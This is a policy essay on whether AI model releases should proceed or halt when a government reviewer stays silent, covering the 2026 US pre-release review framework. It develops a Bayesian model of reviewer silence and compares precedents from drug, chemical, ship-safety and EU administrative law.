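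This kind of halt can be worse for the developer than a formal one. In EU law, an applicant who has waited too long can sue the institution for failing to act. In legal terms, an American developer that holds back its model has chosen to do so. Officials haven't missed a deadline or refused an application, so the developer has no decision to appeal.

GPT-5.6 is an imperfect test of how a developer responds to government silence, because the government asked for a limited release and OpenAI complied. There is no public case yet of a developer that heard nothing for 30 days and had to decide what to do. The claim that such a developer would wait is an inference from the incentives and from OpenAI's compliance with an explicit request.

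Companies may also have motives other than fear. They often accept voluntary rules out of self-interest, as Just Security pointed out in a separate article on the order. *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (Axios, 2026) cites a source who said the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces". A large lab might gladly give up a few weeks in return for influence over the rules or a reputation as the safe choice. It would still wait for approval, but it would be less likely to complain about the delay.

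### Is this licensing?

Critics from different political camps call the arrangement de facto licensing. The Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, published *What Should Be Done* (2026) on the day of the GPT-5.6 preview. Its author had argued when Trump signed the order that it set up an "involuntary licensing/preapproval regime", and now considered that analysis proven correct. The post's main complaint is that nobody, including the administration, knows what a company must do to get a licence. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, used the phrase "de facto licensing regime" in comments quoted by Nolan (2026) in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*.

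Like Thierer, the Center for American Progress concludes that the steps together amount to a licensing system, though it concedes that no single step creates one and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It objects to a president holding this power without a statute, public rules or a court to check it. It imagines the administration naming the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and excluding the Democratic National Committee. The center wants Congress to give presidents a clear power to restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure and judicial review. Someone who agrees with Thierer that the steps amount to licensing might well reject that remedy.

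The label seems to me about half right.

A licensing system normally has an application, a standard and a decision that the applicant can challenge. The public record shows none of these for the 30-day review, and a developer could release a model without approval and break no known rule. But when the main developers treat an official's approval as a condition of launch, that approval functions as a licence.

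The government describes the program as voluntary. Under the order, its policy is to work "collaboratively with the private sector" and to refuse to stifle innovation with burdensome regulation. Altman's description of the talks fits that account, and so does the fact that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google commented on a draft of the framework. The critics can accept all of this because their argument is about what would happen to a company that declined.

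OpenAI took a position between the two. It said in its June 26 announcement that this kind of government access process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users, businesses and cyber defenders. It called its compliance a short-term step and the strongest path to a broad release within weeks, while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process. Earlier that month, OpenAI had asked Congress in its blueprint to let developers deploy without penalty if the government's evaluators ran out of time, but it did not rely on any such rule for its own model.

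### The framework nobody can read

The repeatable process was due in August. On August 3, a White House official said that the framework "was complete by the deadline" and that the administration does not have to "broadcast" everything that is unclassified, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day, officials went through the framework with a group of leading AI companies, while companies that were not invited had to rely on leaks.

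The leaks describe a review of up to 30 days before release. A third Axios *Scoop* (2026), based on people briefed on the meetings, reported these features:

- The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either term.
- It excludes open models, and nothing in it restricts them once a developer has released them.
- During the review, the model sits in a high-security environment with detailed access logs, and employees have only limited access to it.
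- Various administration officials take part in the review, with no single office in charge.

Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. This makes testing more realistic but delay harder on the developer, which has little work left to do on the model while it waits. If the limits on access apply to the developer's own employees, as Nolan suspects, the company can't make much use of the model internally either. Both features give developers a reason to want a firm end to the 30 days.

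When no single office is in charge, one official may be satisfied while another wants more time. Unless somebody has the authority to end the review, the developer will not know whose approval to wait for. With GPT-5.6, two White House offices made the request and two cabinet secretaries took part in the talks.

Excluding open models is odd if the review is meant to prevent irreversible mistakes, since nobody can recall published weights. The exclusion makes more sense if the review is meant to cover the models the government has leverage over. Officials can order a company to shut off access to a closed model, as they did with Anthropic, but a similar order would come too late for an open one.

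None of these reports contains a rule for what happens after the 30 days end. De Mooy raised the question in August, and later reporting has not answered it or given the length of any review under the finished framework. In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covers and who has access to the document.

A lawsuit seeking the framework has so far revealed little more than its title. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act in August and sued on September 1. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) sets out the group's argument that the executive branch now chooses which companies can release their products, with no oversight from Congress or the public. On October 30 the government replied that it had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages,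 and would release none of them.

Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the government's index of those records, which lists a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated July 31. The government withheld it under three exemptions in the Act. One protects classified national security information, which is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August about unclassified things. Another protects privileged government communications, although officials had already gone through the framework with several companies.

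The order classifies the benchmark for cyber capabilities, with good reason, because publishing it could help a hostile government or help a developer train a model to score just below the threshold. Explaining what happens after 30 days would not reveal information that could be misused in these ways.

Without that sentence, outsiders cannot tell which default the United States has. The seven pages might let developers release on day 31, allow officials to extend the review, or commit participants to wait for clearance. If they don't mention the matter, the practice of June and July could continue. Watching releases doesn't help much, because when a company launches a model three weeks after submitting it, the public cannot see whether officials approved it, ran out of questions or never reviewed it. Developers could clear up some of this by publishing the date they submitted each model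 and the date they received any answer, unless the framework's nondisclosure terms forbid it.

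## How much does a reviewer's silence tell us?

If a reviewer has had a model for 30 days and said nothing, the model is probably a little safer than it seemed when its developer filed it, because the reviewer could have objected and didn't. How much safer depends mainly on how likely the reviewer is to have finished the review. A small calculation with illustrative numbers can show the size of the effect.

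### A thousand filings

Suppose developers submit 1,000 models for review, of which 50 are dangerous. The reviewer finishes 90% of the reviews in time. In those reviews, it objects to 80% of the dangerous models and 5% of the safe ones, and otherwise stays silent.

The reviewer finishes with 45 of the 50 dangerous models and objects to 36. The other 14 receive no objection, nine because the reviewer missed the danger and five because the reviewer didn't finish. The reviewer also finishes with 855 of the 950 safe models and objects to about 43, so about 907 receive no objection. In all, about 921 models receive no objection, and 14 of them, or about 1.5%, are dangerous. The risk was 5% at filing, so it is more than two-thirds lower for a model that receives no objection.

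Another reviewer has the same skill but finishes only 20% of its reviews in time. It catches just 8 of the 50 dangerous models, which leaves 42 among the 983 or so that draw no objection. The risk after silence is therefore about 4.3%, only slightly lower than with no review at all.

In symbols, let p be the chance that a filed model is dangerous, r the chance that the review finishes in time, d the chance that a finished review catches a danger, and f the chance that it objects to a safe model. A dangerous model meets with silence unless the reviewer both finishes and catches the danger, so the chance of silence is 1 − rd. For a safe model it is 1 − rf. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, then gives the risk after silence, q:

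q = p(1 − rd) / [p(1 − rd) + (1 − p)(1 − rf)]

If the reviewer examines no filings (r = 0), as happened with new filings at the SEC during the 2025 shutdown, silence carries no information, and the probability that a model is dangerous doesn't change (q = p). If the reviewer examines every filing (r = 100%), a model that draws no objection still has about a 1.1% chance of being dangerous, because the reviewer misses a fifth of the dangerous models. Express approval from the same reviewer would leave the same 1.1% chance.

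### How low the risk has to be

Whether 1.5% is low enough depends on what the two errors cost. Let H be the cost of releasing a dangerous model and D the cost of holding back a safe one. Releasing a model after silence costs qH on average, and holding it back costs (1 − q)D. Proceeding is the better default if the first is smaller, which works out as:

q < D / (H + D)

If a dangerous release is 40 times as bad as a needless hold, the threshold is 1/41, or about 2.4%. Developers should therefore be free to proceed when the first reviewer is silent (1.5%) but should have to wait when the second is (4.3%). Proceeding becomes the better default once a reviewer finishes about 68% of its files in time. The office in the earlier example could examine only twelve models out of twenty, or 60%, so the risk after its silence is 2.7%, just above the threshold.

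This result is fairly sensitive to H. Silence from the two reviewers should lead to opposite defaults only if a dangerous release is between about 22 and 65 times as bad as a needless hold. Below that range, developers should proceed after silence from either reviewer, and above it they should wait for both. Once H passes about 90 times D, even express approval doesn't justify a release, because a 1.1% risk is too high. Someone who thinks a frontier model could help cause a mass-casualty attack will probably put H well above that, so for them better tests matter more than the rule for silence.

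D depends on how long the hold lasts. A developer may lose little in a two-week hold but could lose the whole product in an open-ended one, so the same risk can justify a short hold but not a long one.

Regulators may also weigh the costs differently from society as a whole. Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus (2026), in *Regulation and responsible innovation*, point out that the law requires many agencies to protect consumers, and that an agency that cares little about a firm's profits will be too cautious. Such an agency would use too small a D in the formula. An office whose job is to promote AI might have the opposite bias and use too small an H.

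### Reviewers who always answer

So far we have assumed that a satisfied reviewer says nothing. If reviewers instead always report when they finish, silence means only that the review is unfinished. As long as dangerous and safe models are equally likely to have unfinished reviews, silence leaves the risk at 5%, however skilled the reviewer is.

Answering is still useful because it separates models that passed from models that nobody finished reviewing. Of the 1,000 filings, the faster reviewer would approve about 821, including 9 dangerous ones, and stay silent on 100, including 5 dangerous ones. If satisfied reviewers say nothing, the two groups look identical and the default has to treat all 921 alike. Releasing them all leads to a loss of 560D (14 dangerous models at 40D each). Releasing only the approved models and holding the rest leads to a loss of 455D, made up of 360D for the dangerous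 models the reviewer missed and 95D for the safe models held up. Sending approval letters therefore reduces the loss by 105D without any additional review.

Under the FDA's rule for drug trials, a satisfied official can let the 30 days run out, so silence can be a sign of approval. Under the SANDBOX Act, an agency that finishes on time has to send a record even if it approves the waiver, so its silence is very weak evidence that the waiver is safe. The bill's presumption that a silent agency has no objection may make agencies hurry, but it is a poor guess at what they think.

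### Ten reviews and fifty filings

Suppose an office can complete ten reviews a month. If eleven developers file one month, it finishes about 90% of the reviews, and the risk when it doesn't object falls to 1.5%. If fifty file the next month, it finishes only 20%, and the risk when it doesn't object is still 4.3%. Letting developers proceed by default is then right in the first month but wrong in the second, even though the staff are just as skilled and hard-working.

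A developer can't do much about this. Its model and file are the same in both months, and silence is weaker evidence only because thirty-nine other companies have filed. The flooding objection to the SANDBOX Act is therefore about more than workload, because a flood of applications also makes an agency's silence less informative.

The reviewer can recover some of the loss by choosing which files to read first. The 20% figure assumes it picks at random. If it can use the paperwork to pick out worrying models, and so reaches 70% of the dangerous ones with the same ten reviews, the risk after silence falls to about 2.3%, just under the threshold. This depends on honest paperwork, because a developer that knows how the office chooses can write a file that raises no concern.

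Little is public about the capacity of the American reviewer. CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). It also has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its reports on AI systems. These facts make 90% a bold assumption for r, but they don't give a figure for it. A tiny office with four files may finish them all, and other agencies take part in the 30-day review.

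### Hard cases take longer

The calculation also assumes that a reviewer is as likely to finish reviewing a dangerous model in time as a safe one. That may be wrong, because a model with ambiguous test results needs more tests, and officials are more likely to disagree about it.

Suppose a reviewer is assessing 950 safe models and 50 dangerous ones, and always answers after finishing a review. The reviewer finishes in time for 90% of the safe models but only half of the dangerous ones. The models that get no answer are then 95 safe ones and 25 dangerous ones, so silence raises the probability that a model is dangerous from 5% to about 21%. In this case, proceeding by default would release the models that the reviewer found hardest to assess.

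If satisfied reviewers stay silent, the effect is much weaker. The 25 dangerous models whose reviews are unfinished are mixed in with hundreds of safe ones that passed, so the risk after silence is about 3.2%. That is above the threshold but below the 5% at filing. Under this arrangement, the risk after silence would exceed 5% only if the reviewer finished reviewing fewer than about 6% of the dangerous models.

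Some dangers are also quick to find. If a model gives working instructions for a nerve agent on the second day of testing, the reviewer can object on the third. Silence late in a review may mean that the model has no glaring fault but might have a subtle one. A deadline can push a reviewer to finish a hard case badly, as some evidence on rushed drug reviews suggests. That would lower d instead of r.

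### Releasing first and withdrawing later

We have so far treated H as fixed, as if nobody could do anything about a dangerous model after release. If a regulator can withdraw the model, H may be much smaller.

Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2023), in *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, study a regulator deciding whether to allow something, such as a merger, whose effects nobody can yet predict. If the regulator allows it, the effects later become public, and the regulator can then order the firm to undo it at a cost. They prove that, if the firm would go ahead in any case, the regulator should block the activity in advance only if it expects more harm than good and undoing the activity later would cost more than a certain amount. When undoing costs less than that, the regulator should allow even an activity it expects to be harmful on average, because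 it can learn the actual effects and reverse the activity if they are bad. This knowledge is worth more when the effects are more uncertain and would last longer.

In the running example, suppose that a dangerous model is discovered after doing a tenth of its harm, which is 4D, and that withdrawing it adds another 2D. H falls from 40D to 6D and the threshold rises to 1/7, or about 14%. Developers could then proceed after silence from the overloaded reviewer, or with no review at all. But if the regulator withdraws only half of the dangerous models in time, H averages 23D and the threshold drops to 4.2%. Developers could then no longer proceed after the overloaded reviewer's silence, because it leaves a 4.3% chance that the model is dangerous.

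An office with too few people to review models before release may also have too few to watch them afterwards. Ottaviani and Wickelgren assume that the effects become known without monitoring. This is partly realistic for AI, since users and security researchers report many faults without being asked, but somebody in government still has to read the reports and act.

Published weights are the clearest case against releasing first, because H stays at 40D however good the monitoring is. With other products, the firm may have some control over how hard withdrawal is. Ottaviani and Wickelgren give the example of Facebook, which made a break-up harder by starting to integrate its platform with WhatsApp's after buying the company. An AI developer could similarly make withdrawal harder by rushing its model into the software of hospitals and banks.

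A regulator's power to withdraw permission can also do harm. A firm may abandon a worthwhile project because it fears losing its investment, and the two economists find cases where the regulator would do better to promise not to reconsider. The same fear gives American developers a reason to wait for explicit approval.

### Approval, withdrawal and liability

Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani (2018), in *Regulation with Experimentation*, add testing before release to the problem. Their regulator watches evidence about a product build up and acts at three levels of confidence that the product is good. It rejects the product if confidence falls to the lowest level, allows it onto the market once confidence reaches the highest, and withdraws it later if confidence drops to the middle one. The regulator therefore requires more confidence to let a product onto the market than to keep it there. Tests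 before release cost money but don't expose the public to a bad product, so it is worth being surer at that stage.

With the same middling evidence, then, the regulator should keep a new model off the market but leave an existing one on it. This is a good argument for halting by default before release and proceeding by default once a product is in use. It applies less well to a model that people can copy, since withdrawing it achieves little.

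The same economists compare prior approval with liability, under which the firm pays for the harm its product does. Liability works better when the firm captures most of the product's benefits. If it captures all of them, making it pay for all the harm produces the ideal outcome without any approval, because the firm's gains and losses then match society's. If much of the benefit goes to other people, full liability makes the firm give up on good products too early, and approval with fairly lenient standards works better.

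Covid vaccines are their example of a product with large benefits to others. In their model, it is best to approve such products sooner, learn from their use and lift liability. They place aircraft in the middle. The US Federal Aviation Administration certified the Boeing 737 MAX 394 days after its first flight and left much of the checking to industry, which also faced liability. This example weakens the case for relying on later correction, because neither the prospect of lawsuits nor the power to ground the aircraft prevented a second fatal crash.

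Frontier models probably bring large benefits to people other than their developers, which would favour approval over liability. Henry and colleagues also put no limit on the damages a firm can pay. A real developer can't pay more than it is worth, so liability would deter least where H is highest, which is another reason to favour approval. But their case for approval also assumes that the regulator never falls behind, so it leaves out the overload that makes a default necessary.

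### Disagreement about the starting risk

Nobody knows p for frontier models, and it can't be calculated from the formula. With the faster reviewer and a 2.4% threshold, silence changes the decision only if p is between about 2.4% and 7.9%. If p is lower, developers could proceed without a review, and if it is higher, they should wait even if this reviewer doesn't object. With the overloaded reviewer, the range shrinks to between 2.4% and 2.9%, so the default depends almost entirely on one's estimate of p before the review.

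People who start with different values of p will therefore draw different conclusions from silence. A developer who starts at 1% will put the risk at about 0.8% after the overloaded reviewer says nothing, and will want to release. An official who starts at 5% will put it at 4.3% and want to wait. They can agree about the reviewer's speed and skill, and about how bad each error would be, and still want opposite defaults.

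Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, model this sort of disagreement. They assume that developers are more optimistic than the rest of society and that the regulator cannot see what a developer believes. A tax on expected harm then fails, because the regulator doesn't know how a developer will respond to it. They propose that the regulator choose between immediate release and a limited test, then use the results to allow or withdraw the product. This staged release doesn't require the two sides to agree on p at the start.

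Guerreiro and colleagues also contrast two earlier economic models of AI. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, society learns about the risk of disaster as time passes, which is a reason to delay. In Gans's model, people learn about the risk by using the technology, which can be a reason to adopt it faster if they can reverse the decision. OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the second view, saying in an interview they quote that the only appropriate way to address the risks was "to ship product and learn". That is reasonable for faults that show up early and do limited damage, but much less so for a fault that first shows up as a catastrophe.

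Even a careful outsider would struggle to estimate the other quantities for the American review. Trump's order gives the director of the National Security Agency authority to set the classified benchmark and decide which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that outsiders then cannot catch errors, and proposes that federally funded research centers assess the standards. Without such a check, the public cannot tell whether d is 80% or 20%. If d is 20%, the risk would be 4.3% even after the faster reviewer's silence.

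### How developers and reviewers respond to the rule

The formula treats p, r and d as fixed, but the default can change them because developers decide what to file and when. *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas* (Carpenter and Ting, 2007) models a firm that knows more about its product than the regulator does. The firm can run tests whose results are public, and then file, test again or give up. Firms with the best private information and good early results tend to file first, so the regulator can learn from the timing of an application. If tests are cheap and a firm still hasn't filed after a promising result, the regulator may suspect that the firm knows something bad.

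In their model, the regulator can deter the worst products but not those just below its standard. Their data give a rough idea of what gets past a demanding reviewer. Of 1,071 new drugs that the FDA approved from 1984 onwards, 6.1% later left the market in at least one other highly developed country. Leaving a foreign market does not prove that a drug was dangerous. Still, these drugs had express approval, normally after three phases of human trials, so the 1.1% risk after approval in the running example may be too low.

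Carpenter and Ting assume that the regulator always answers. If silence counts as approval, a developer with a doubtful model has a further reason to time its submission, because approval is most likely when the office is busiest. If such developers wait for busy months and raise p in those months from 5% to 8%, then with r at 20%, the risk after silence is about 6.9% instead of 4.3%. A developer with a clearly safe model gains less from waiting for a busy month. Under halt-by-default, nobody gains from it, since a busy office would only delay them further.

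The reviewer's effort can also depend on the default. Stephenson (2007), in *Bureaucratic Decision Costs and Endogenous Agency Expertise*, found that making it harder for an agency to regulate gives it more reason to investigate first if it would regulate without learning more. It has less reason to investigate if it would otherwise leave things alone, because it is less likely to use what it finds. An agency under the SANDBOX Act could easily be inclined to leave things alone, since denying a waiver takes far more work than staying silent. If Stephenson's result carries over, the bill would lower r and d as well as making a missed deadline count as no objection.

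The choice of default can also affect the developer's own safety research. In a model by Figueroa and colleagues, a regulator with a limited budget for investigations can act only once a product is on the market. The regulator may also have the power to ban a product without proof of harm, which means halting by default after an inconclusive investigation. They find this power efficient when the expected harm is very large but would withhold it when the expected harm is moderate, which roughly matches the cost threshold.

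They then ask whether the firm would look for harm itself before release. If the regulator will allow a product whose harm is unknown, a firm that discovers the harm gains nothing and faces a fine, so it doesn't look. If the regulator would otherwise ban the product, evidence about the harm may persuade it to allow the product, so the firm has a reason to investigate as long as the fine would leave it some profit. By this reasoning, proceed-by-default could leave both the reviewer and the developer knowing less about an AI model. The effect is probably weaker for AI than for the products they consider, which firms cannot easily modify. An AI developer that finds a fault before release can often fix it, so it has a reason to look under either default.

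## What happened where silence counted as approval, or stopped doing so?

Economic theory suggests that a default affects how thoroughly reviewers check applications and when companies file them. Lawmakers have switched defaults in several fields, which provides some practical experience. In the United States, silence stopped counting as approval for new drugs in 1962 and for new chemicals in 2016. Under a 1974 treaty, silence began to count as acceptance of international rules on ship safety. Lawmakers changed other rules at the same time as each switch, so the effects of the default are hard to separate from those of the other changes.

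### Thalidomide and the sixty days

The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 required American companies to show that a new drug was safe before they sold it. An application took effect on the sixtieth day after filing unless the government acted first. The government could postpone that date in writing, to at most 180 days after filing, or refuse the application after offering the company a hearing. It could refuse if it had too little information to tell whether the drug was safe.

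Frances Kelsey joined the FDA as a medical officer in August 1960. About a month later, her supervisors gave her an application for thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in much of Europe, because they thought a sleeping pill would be easy for a beginner. In an oral history for the FDA, Kelsey recalled that a drug was approved automatically if the reviewers had no objection or "if we forgot that the 60 days had elapsed". Only twelve or thirteen medical officers reviewed new drugs, some of them half-time. On day 59 of every application, reviewers got a reminder to write to the company if they had concerns, but Kelsey understood that the office had once missed the deadline anyway.

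Kelsey and two colleagues found problems with the thalidomide file, none of which concerned birth defects. The chemist, who read German, caught mistakes in the translation of the original studies. The pharmacologist questioned how well the body absorbed the drug, since animals could take large doses unharmed but absorbed very little of it. Kelsey reviewed the evidence from patients and thought many of the thirty or so doctors' reports were closer to testimonials than to scientific studies.

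Refusing the application would have meant offering a hearing. Barbara Moulton, a former FDA reviewer, told Kelsey it would be easier to find the application incomplete, according to the writer Jennifer Vanderbes in Scientific American's *Was Thalidomide Safe?* Kelsey did so on November 10, 1960, just before her time ran out, and the sixty days started again. Richardson-Merrell, the American company, sent more information, which the reviewers also found inadequate. The clock restarted several times, the FDA historian John Swann explained in WTOP's *She stood between a dangerous drug and a generation of American babies* (2024).

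These letters took some work, because reviewers had to list the deficiencies. Kelsey thought it unsporting to leave a file untouched for sixty days and then send a letter at the end. But a reviewer did not have to prove that the drug was dangerous, and any of the three reviewers could hold it up.

Early in 1961, Kelsey read a letter in the December 31 issue of the *British Medical Journal* about patients on thalidomide who had developed painful tingling in their arms and feet. If the FDA had not sent Merrell a letter within the first sixty days, the company could have been selling the drug since November, before the warning was printed. Kelsey asked Merrell for more proof of safety, and the application was still pending when reports of birth defects arrived from Europe at the end of 1961. Merrell withdrew the application the following March. By one estimate, more than 10,000 children in 46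 countries were born with deformities because their mothers had taken the drug.

Kelsey was right to hold the drug back, but she also had time to do so. She recalled that she was not swamped with work at first, and the thalidomide file ran to only four volumes, each about the size of a city phone book. A reviewer with many more files might have cleared an apparently harmless sleeping pill to make time for others. People also remember the case because the drug turned out to be dangerous. If thalidomide had been safe, a new official who held it up for a year and a half over the quality of the paperwork would probably have become an example of red tape.

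The sixty-day rule applied only to sales. The 1938 act exempted drugs that companies supplied to experts for research, so Merrell could give thalidomide to American doctors for trials without waiting for the FDA. Some American children were harmed as a result.

### Express approval after 1962

Kelsey's story reached the newspapers in July 1962, and public support for stricter drug laws grew quickly. That October, the *Drug Amendments of 1962* ended silent approval. The FDA had 180 days, or longer if the company agreed, to either approve an application or offer the company a hearing. The amendments contain no rule for what happens if the FDA does neither. Since nobody may sell a new drug without an approval in effect, the drug has to wait.

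Silent approval had not let thalidomide onto the American market, so the case was a near miss for the old rule. Congress had a stronger reason to act on trials, where the exemption had done actual harm. It allowed the FDA to require reports of animal tests before a company tried a drug on people. The 30-day rule for drug trials grew out of that power, so silence from the FDA came to block sales but let most trials proceed.

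The amendments also raised the standard for approval. A company already had to show that its drug was safe, and now it also had to provide "substantial evidence" from well-controlled studies that the drug worked. This made applications much more expensive to prepare, regardless of what happened when the FDA missed its deadline.

### Peltzman's missing drugs

In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman published an estimate of the amendments' cost. Companies introduced about 42 drugs with new active ingredients a year from 1951 to 1962, and about 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), a sympathetic account, reports that Peltzman held the amendments responsible for halving the number of new drugs and doubling the cost of developing one, without reducing the proportion of new drugs that did not work. He put the net cost at $300–400 million a year in sickness and death that the missing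 drugs could have prevented.

Peltzman was measuring the harm done when useful drugs are never developed. Regulators rarely get blamed for this harm because the patients who die don't know that a drug could have saved them, whereas patients harmed by a bad drug can name it. In the earlier formula, his estimate implies that Congress had set D, the harm from holding back something safe, far too low.

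According to a 1977 essay on the Cato Institute's website, this study and others like it at first met an "exceedingly chilly reception" from policy experts. McGuire, Nelson and Spavins (1975) challenged Peltzman's analysis in a comment, *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*. One problem is that Peltzman judged the quality of drugs partly by whether doctors kept prescribing them. That works only if doctors can tell from their own patients whether a drug is effective, and Congress had demanded controlled studies because it doubted that they could.

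The number of new drugs might also have fallen without the amendments, for example because researchers had already made the easier discoveries. Economists later tested this by comparing the United States with Britain, whose drug companies worked under different rules. British research productivity also fell, but by less, so the amendments probably explain only part of the American decline.

Even a perfect estimate of the amendments' effect would not isolate the effect of the default. According to a Cato Institute article on the same "drug lag", by 1976 developing a drug cost $24 million, at least ten times as much as in the early 1960s, and took most of a decade. Waiting for a late answer from the FDA can account for only some of that. A company would still have to spend years on trials to prove effectiveness if the FDA's silence counted as approval, because the FDA could refuse an application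 without those trials. Peltzman's figures are therefore good evidence that demanding proof is expensive, but much weaker evidence against halt-by-default.

### Chemicals before and after 2016

Congress made a similar switch for industrial chemicals half a century later. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, a company had to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before making a new chemical, but did not have to supply a minimum set of safety data. The EPA had 90 days to review the notice and could demand tests or set conditions in that time. If it did nothing, production could begin, according to Toxic-Free Future's *An abbreviated guide to the Frank R. Lautenberg Chemical Safety*. The agency blocked or restricted some chemicals every year but allowed most. By 2005 it had acted to reduce the risks of about 3,500 of the roughly 32,000 chemicals that companies had submitted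 for review.

Under this arrangement, the EPA had to find a reason to intervene within 90 days, even when a notice contained little information about a chemical's toxicity. The company could wait without adding anything, and it had no bad results to report if it had run no tests.

The Lautenberg Act of 2016 requires the EPA to make a finding on a chemical's risk before production can start. If the agency lacks the information to judge the risk, it must issue an order limiting or prohibiting the chemical until it has more. Missing data used to benefit the company but now leads to a restriction, so the number of restrictions would rise even if every review finished on time. Harvard's Environmental and Energy Law Program (2025) also counts a revision of the law's "unreasonable risk" standard among the major changes. Chemicals therefore have the same problem as drugs, because Congress changed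 the default and the standard together.

The act took effect as soon as President Obama signed it on June 22, 2016, when several hundred chemicals were already in review, according to EPA's *Day 90 Report* (2016). Companies that had expected a set date after which they could start production now had to wait for a decision.

EPA reviews of new chemicals have often taken a long time. The GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2023 that of the reviews the EPA completed from 2017 through 2022, it typically finished less than 10% within 90 days. The American Chemistry Council, the industry's main lobby group, has since counted 453 new chemicals under review, of which 416 were past the 90 days and 307 had been waiting for more than a year. Its count somewhat exaggerates how long an ordinary review takes, because slow cases stay on the pending list longer and so make up a disproportionate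 share of it. The GAO's figure does not have this problem because it covers completed reviews.

Under the old rule, companies could already have been making those 416 chemicals unless the EPA had intervened. How alarming that is depends on what the EPA would have done in its 90 days. In the running example, if a reviewer finished 10% of its files in time, the risk after silence would be about 4.6%, barely below the 5% at filing. But the EPA would presumably work faster if its silence counted as approval, or at least look for the worst cases first. We therefore can't tell from its record since 2016 how often it would miss the deadline if the old default returned.

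Before 2016, if the EPA missed its deadline for reviewing a chemical, it lost its main chance to restrict the chemical before production, and the company was unaffected. Now the agency must still finish the review, and it must refund the company's fee unless the company was responsible for the delay. These consequences are minor for the EPA. Most of the burden of a late review now falls on the company, which cannot make the agency work faster.

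The parties disagree about why reviews are late. The EPA blamed a shortage of staff and money. GAO's *New Chemicals Program* (2025) called for a systematic process to manage and assess the program's performance. Borst (2025) reported in *Watchdog pins blame on EPA for chemical review delays* that this put the auditors on the manufacturers' side. The environmental group EDF examined cases submitted between June 2016 and April 2025 and concluded that companies caused most of the delay.

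EDF also calls it a myth that the law requires the EPA to finish within 90 days. That goes too far, since the 90-day period is still in the statute and missing it triggers the refund. But EDF is right that Congress put the finding ahead of the deadline. If companies do cause most of the delay by sending data late, bringing back silent approval would reward them for it. Stopping the clock while the agency waits for a company's answer would solve that problem without releasing anything unreviewed. If the EPA is disorganized, as the GAO thinks, changing the clock won't help much and the agency needs better management.

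### Ship safety, where silence made the rules stricter

Governments moved in the opposite direction on maritime safety. The International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS) sets rules on things like lifeboats and fire protection. Under the 1960 version, an amendment took effect only after two-thirds of member countries had accepted it. Governments kept agreeing on amendments that too few of them then formally accepted.

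The IMO, the UN's shipping agency, notes that under such rules it usually took more acceptances to amend a treaty than to bring it into force. Suppose a treaty takes effect once 25 countries accept it, and 90 eventually join. An amendment then needs 60 acceptances, two-thirds of the members. Each new member makes the treaty more important and harder to update. An amendment can stall even if few governments oppose it, because ratifying a new rule about fire doors, for example, may never reach the top of a parliament's agenda.

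In 1974, governments wrote a new version of SOLAS, the convention on safety of life at sea, that included the amendments agreed until then. It also introduced tacit acceptance, under which an amendment enters into force on a set date unless enough countries object first, according to UN Atlas of the Oceans' *SOLAS Convention*. Objections stop most technical amendments only if they come from more than a third of the member countries, or from countries that together have at least half of the world's merchant shipping by tonnage. A country that objects in time is not bound by the new rule, even if the amendment takes effect for everyone else.

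The 1974 convention, which needed express acceptance, took more than five and a half years to enter into force, according to the legal database i-law. Amendments adopted in May 2018 took less than twenty months, entering into force in January 2020. Three earlier sets of amendments, going back to May 2016, took effect on the same day so that shipbuilders could prepare for one date instead of four.

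As with the Dodd-Frank hammer, inaction now leads to stricter rules. Someone who wants strict regulation of AI models should therefore want releases to halt by default, and might well want updates to the safety standards to proceed by default. An AI treaty that needed two-thirds of its members to ratify every change to its testing rules would go out of date much faster than a treaty about lifeboats.

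Silence also means something different in the SOLAS procedure than in a drug review. Governments negotiate the text and adopt it by vote in an IMO committee before the objection period starts, so a silent government has had an earlier chance to speak, though nobody in its capital may have read the amendment. Under tacit acceptance, a country can take on new duties that its parliament never considered and that it may lack the inspectors to enforce. This may be why SOLAS still requires express acceptance for changes to the treaty's main articles.

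### Silent approval in European administrative law

National authorities carry out most EU law under their own procedures, as Athanasiadou and Eliantonio explain, so what silence means for an applicant usually depends on the country. *The Sound of Silence in European Administrative Law* (Dragos, Kovač and Tolsma, 2020) collects studies of countries from Portugal to Serbia. Several of these countries adopted silent approval as a general rule to help citizens deal with slow officials, then added long lists of exceptions.

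Since 2006, the EU's Services Directive has pushed member countries to treat silence as approval. It covers businesses such as builders, hotels and consultants. A country that requires a permit must publish a time limit for deciding on it, which starts once the applicant has submitted all the documents. The authority can extend the limit once if the case is complex. If the authority doesn't answer in time, the business has its permit. A country can choose another rule for an overriding reason of public interest, which includes protecting third parties.

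In Spain, an application normally succeeds if the authority misses its deadline. The exceptions include activities that could harm the environment, rights over public property and claims for compensation from the state. Once an application has been approved by silence, any late decision has to confirm the approval. However, the approval is void if the applicant didn't meet the essential legal requirements for it. Under Spanish planning law, likewise, nobody can gain the right through silence to build something that the local plan forbids.

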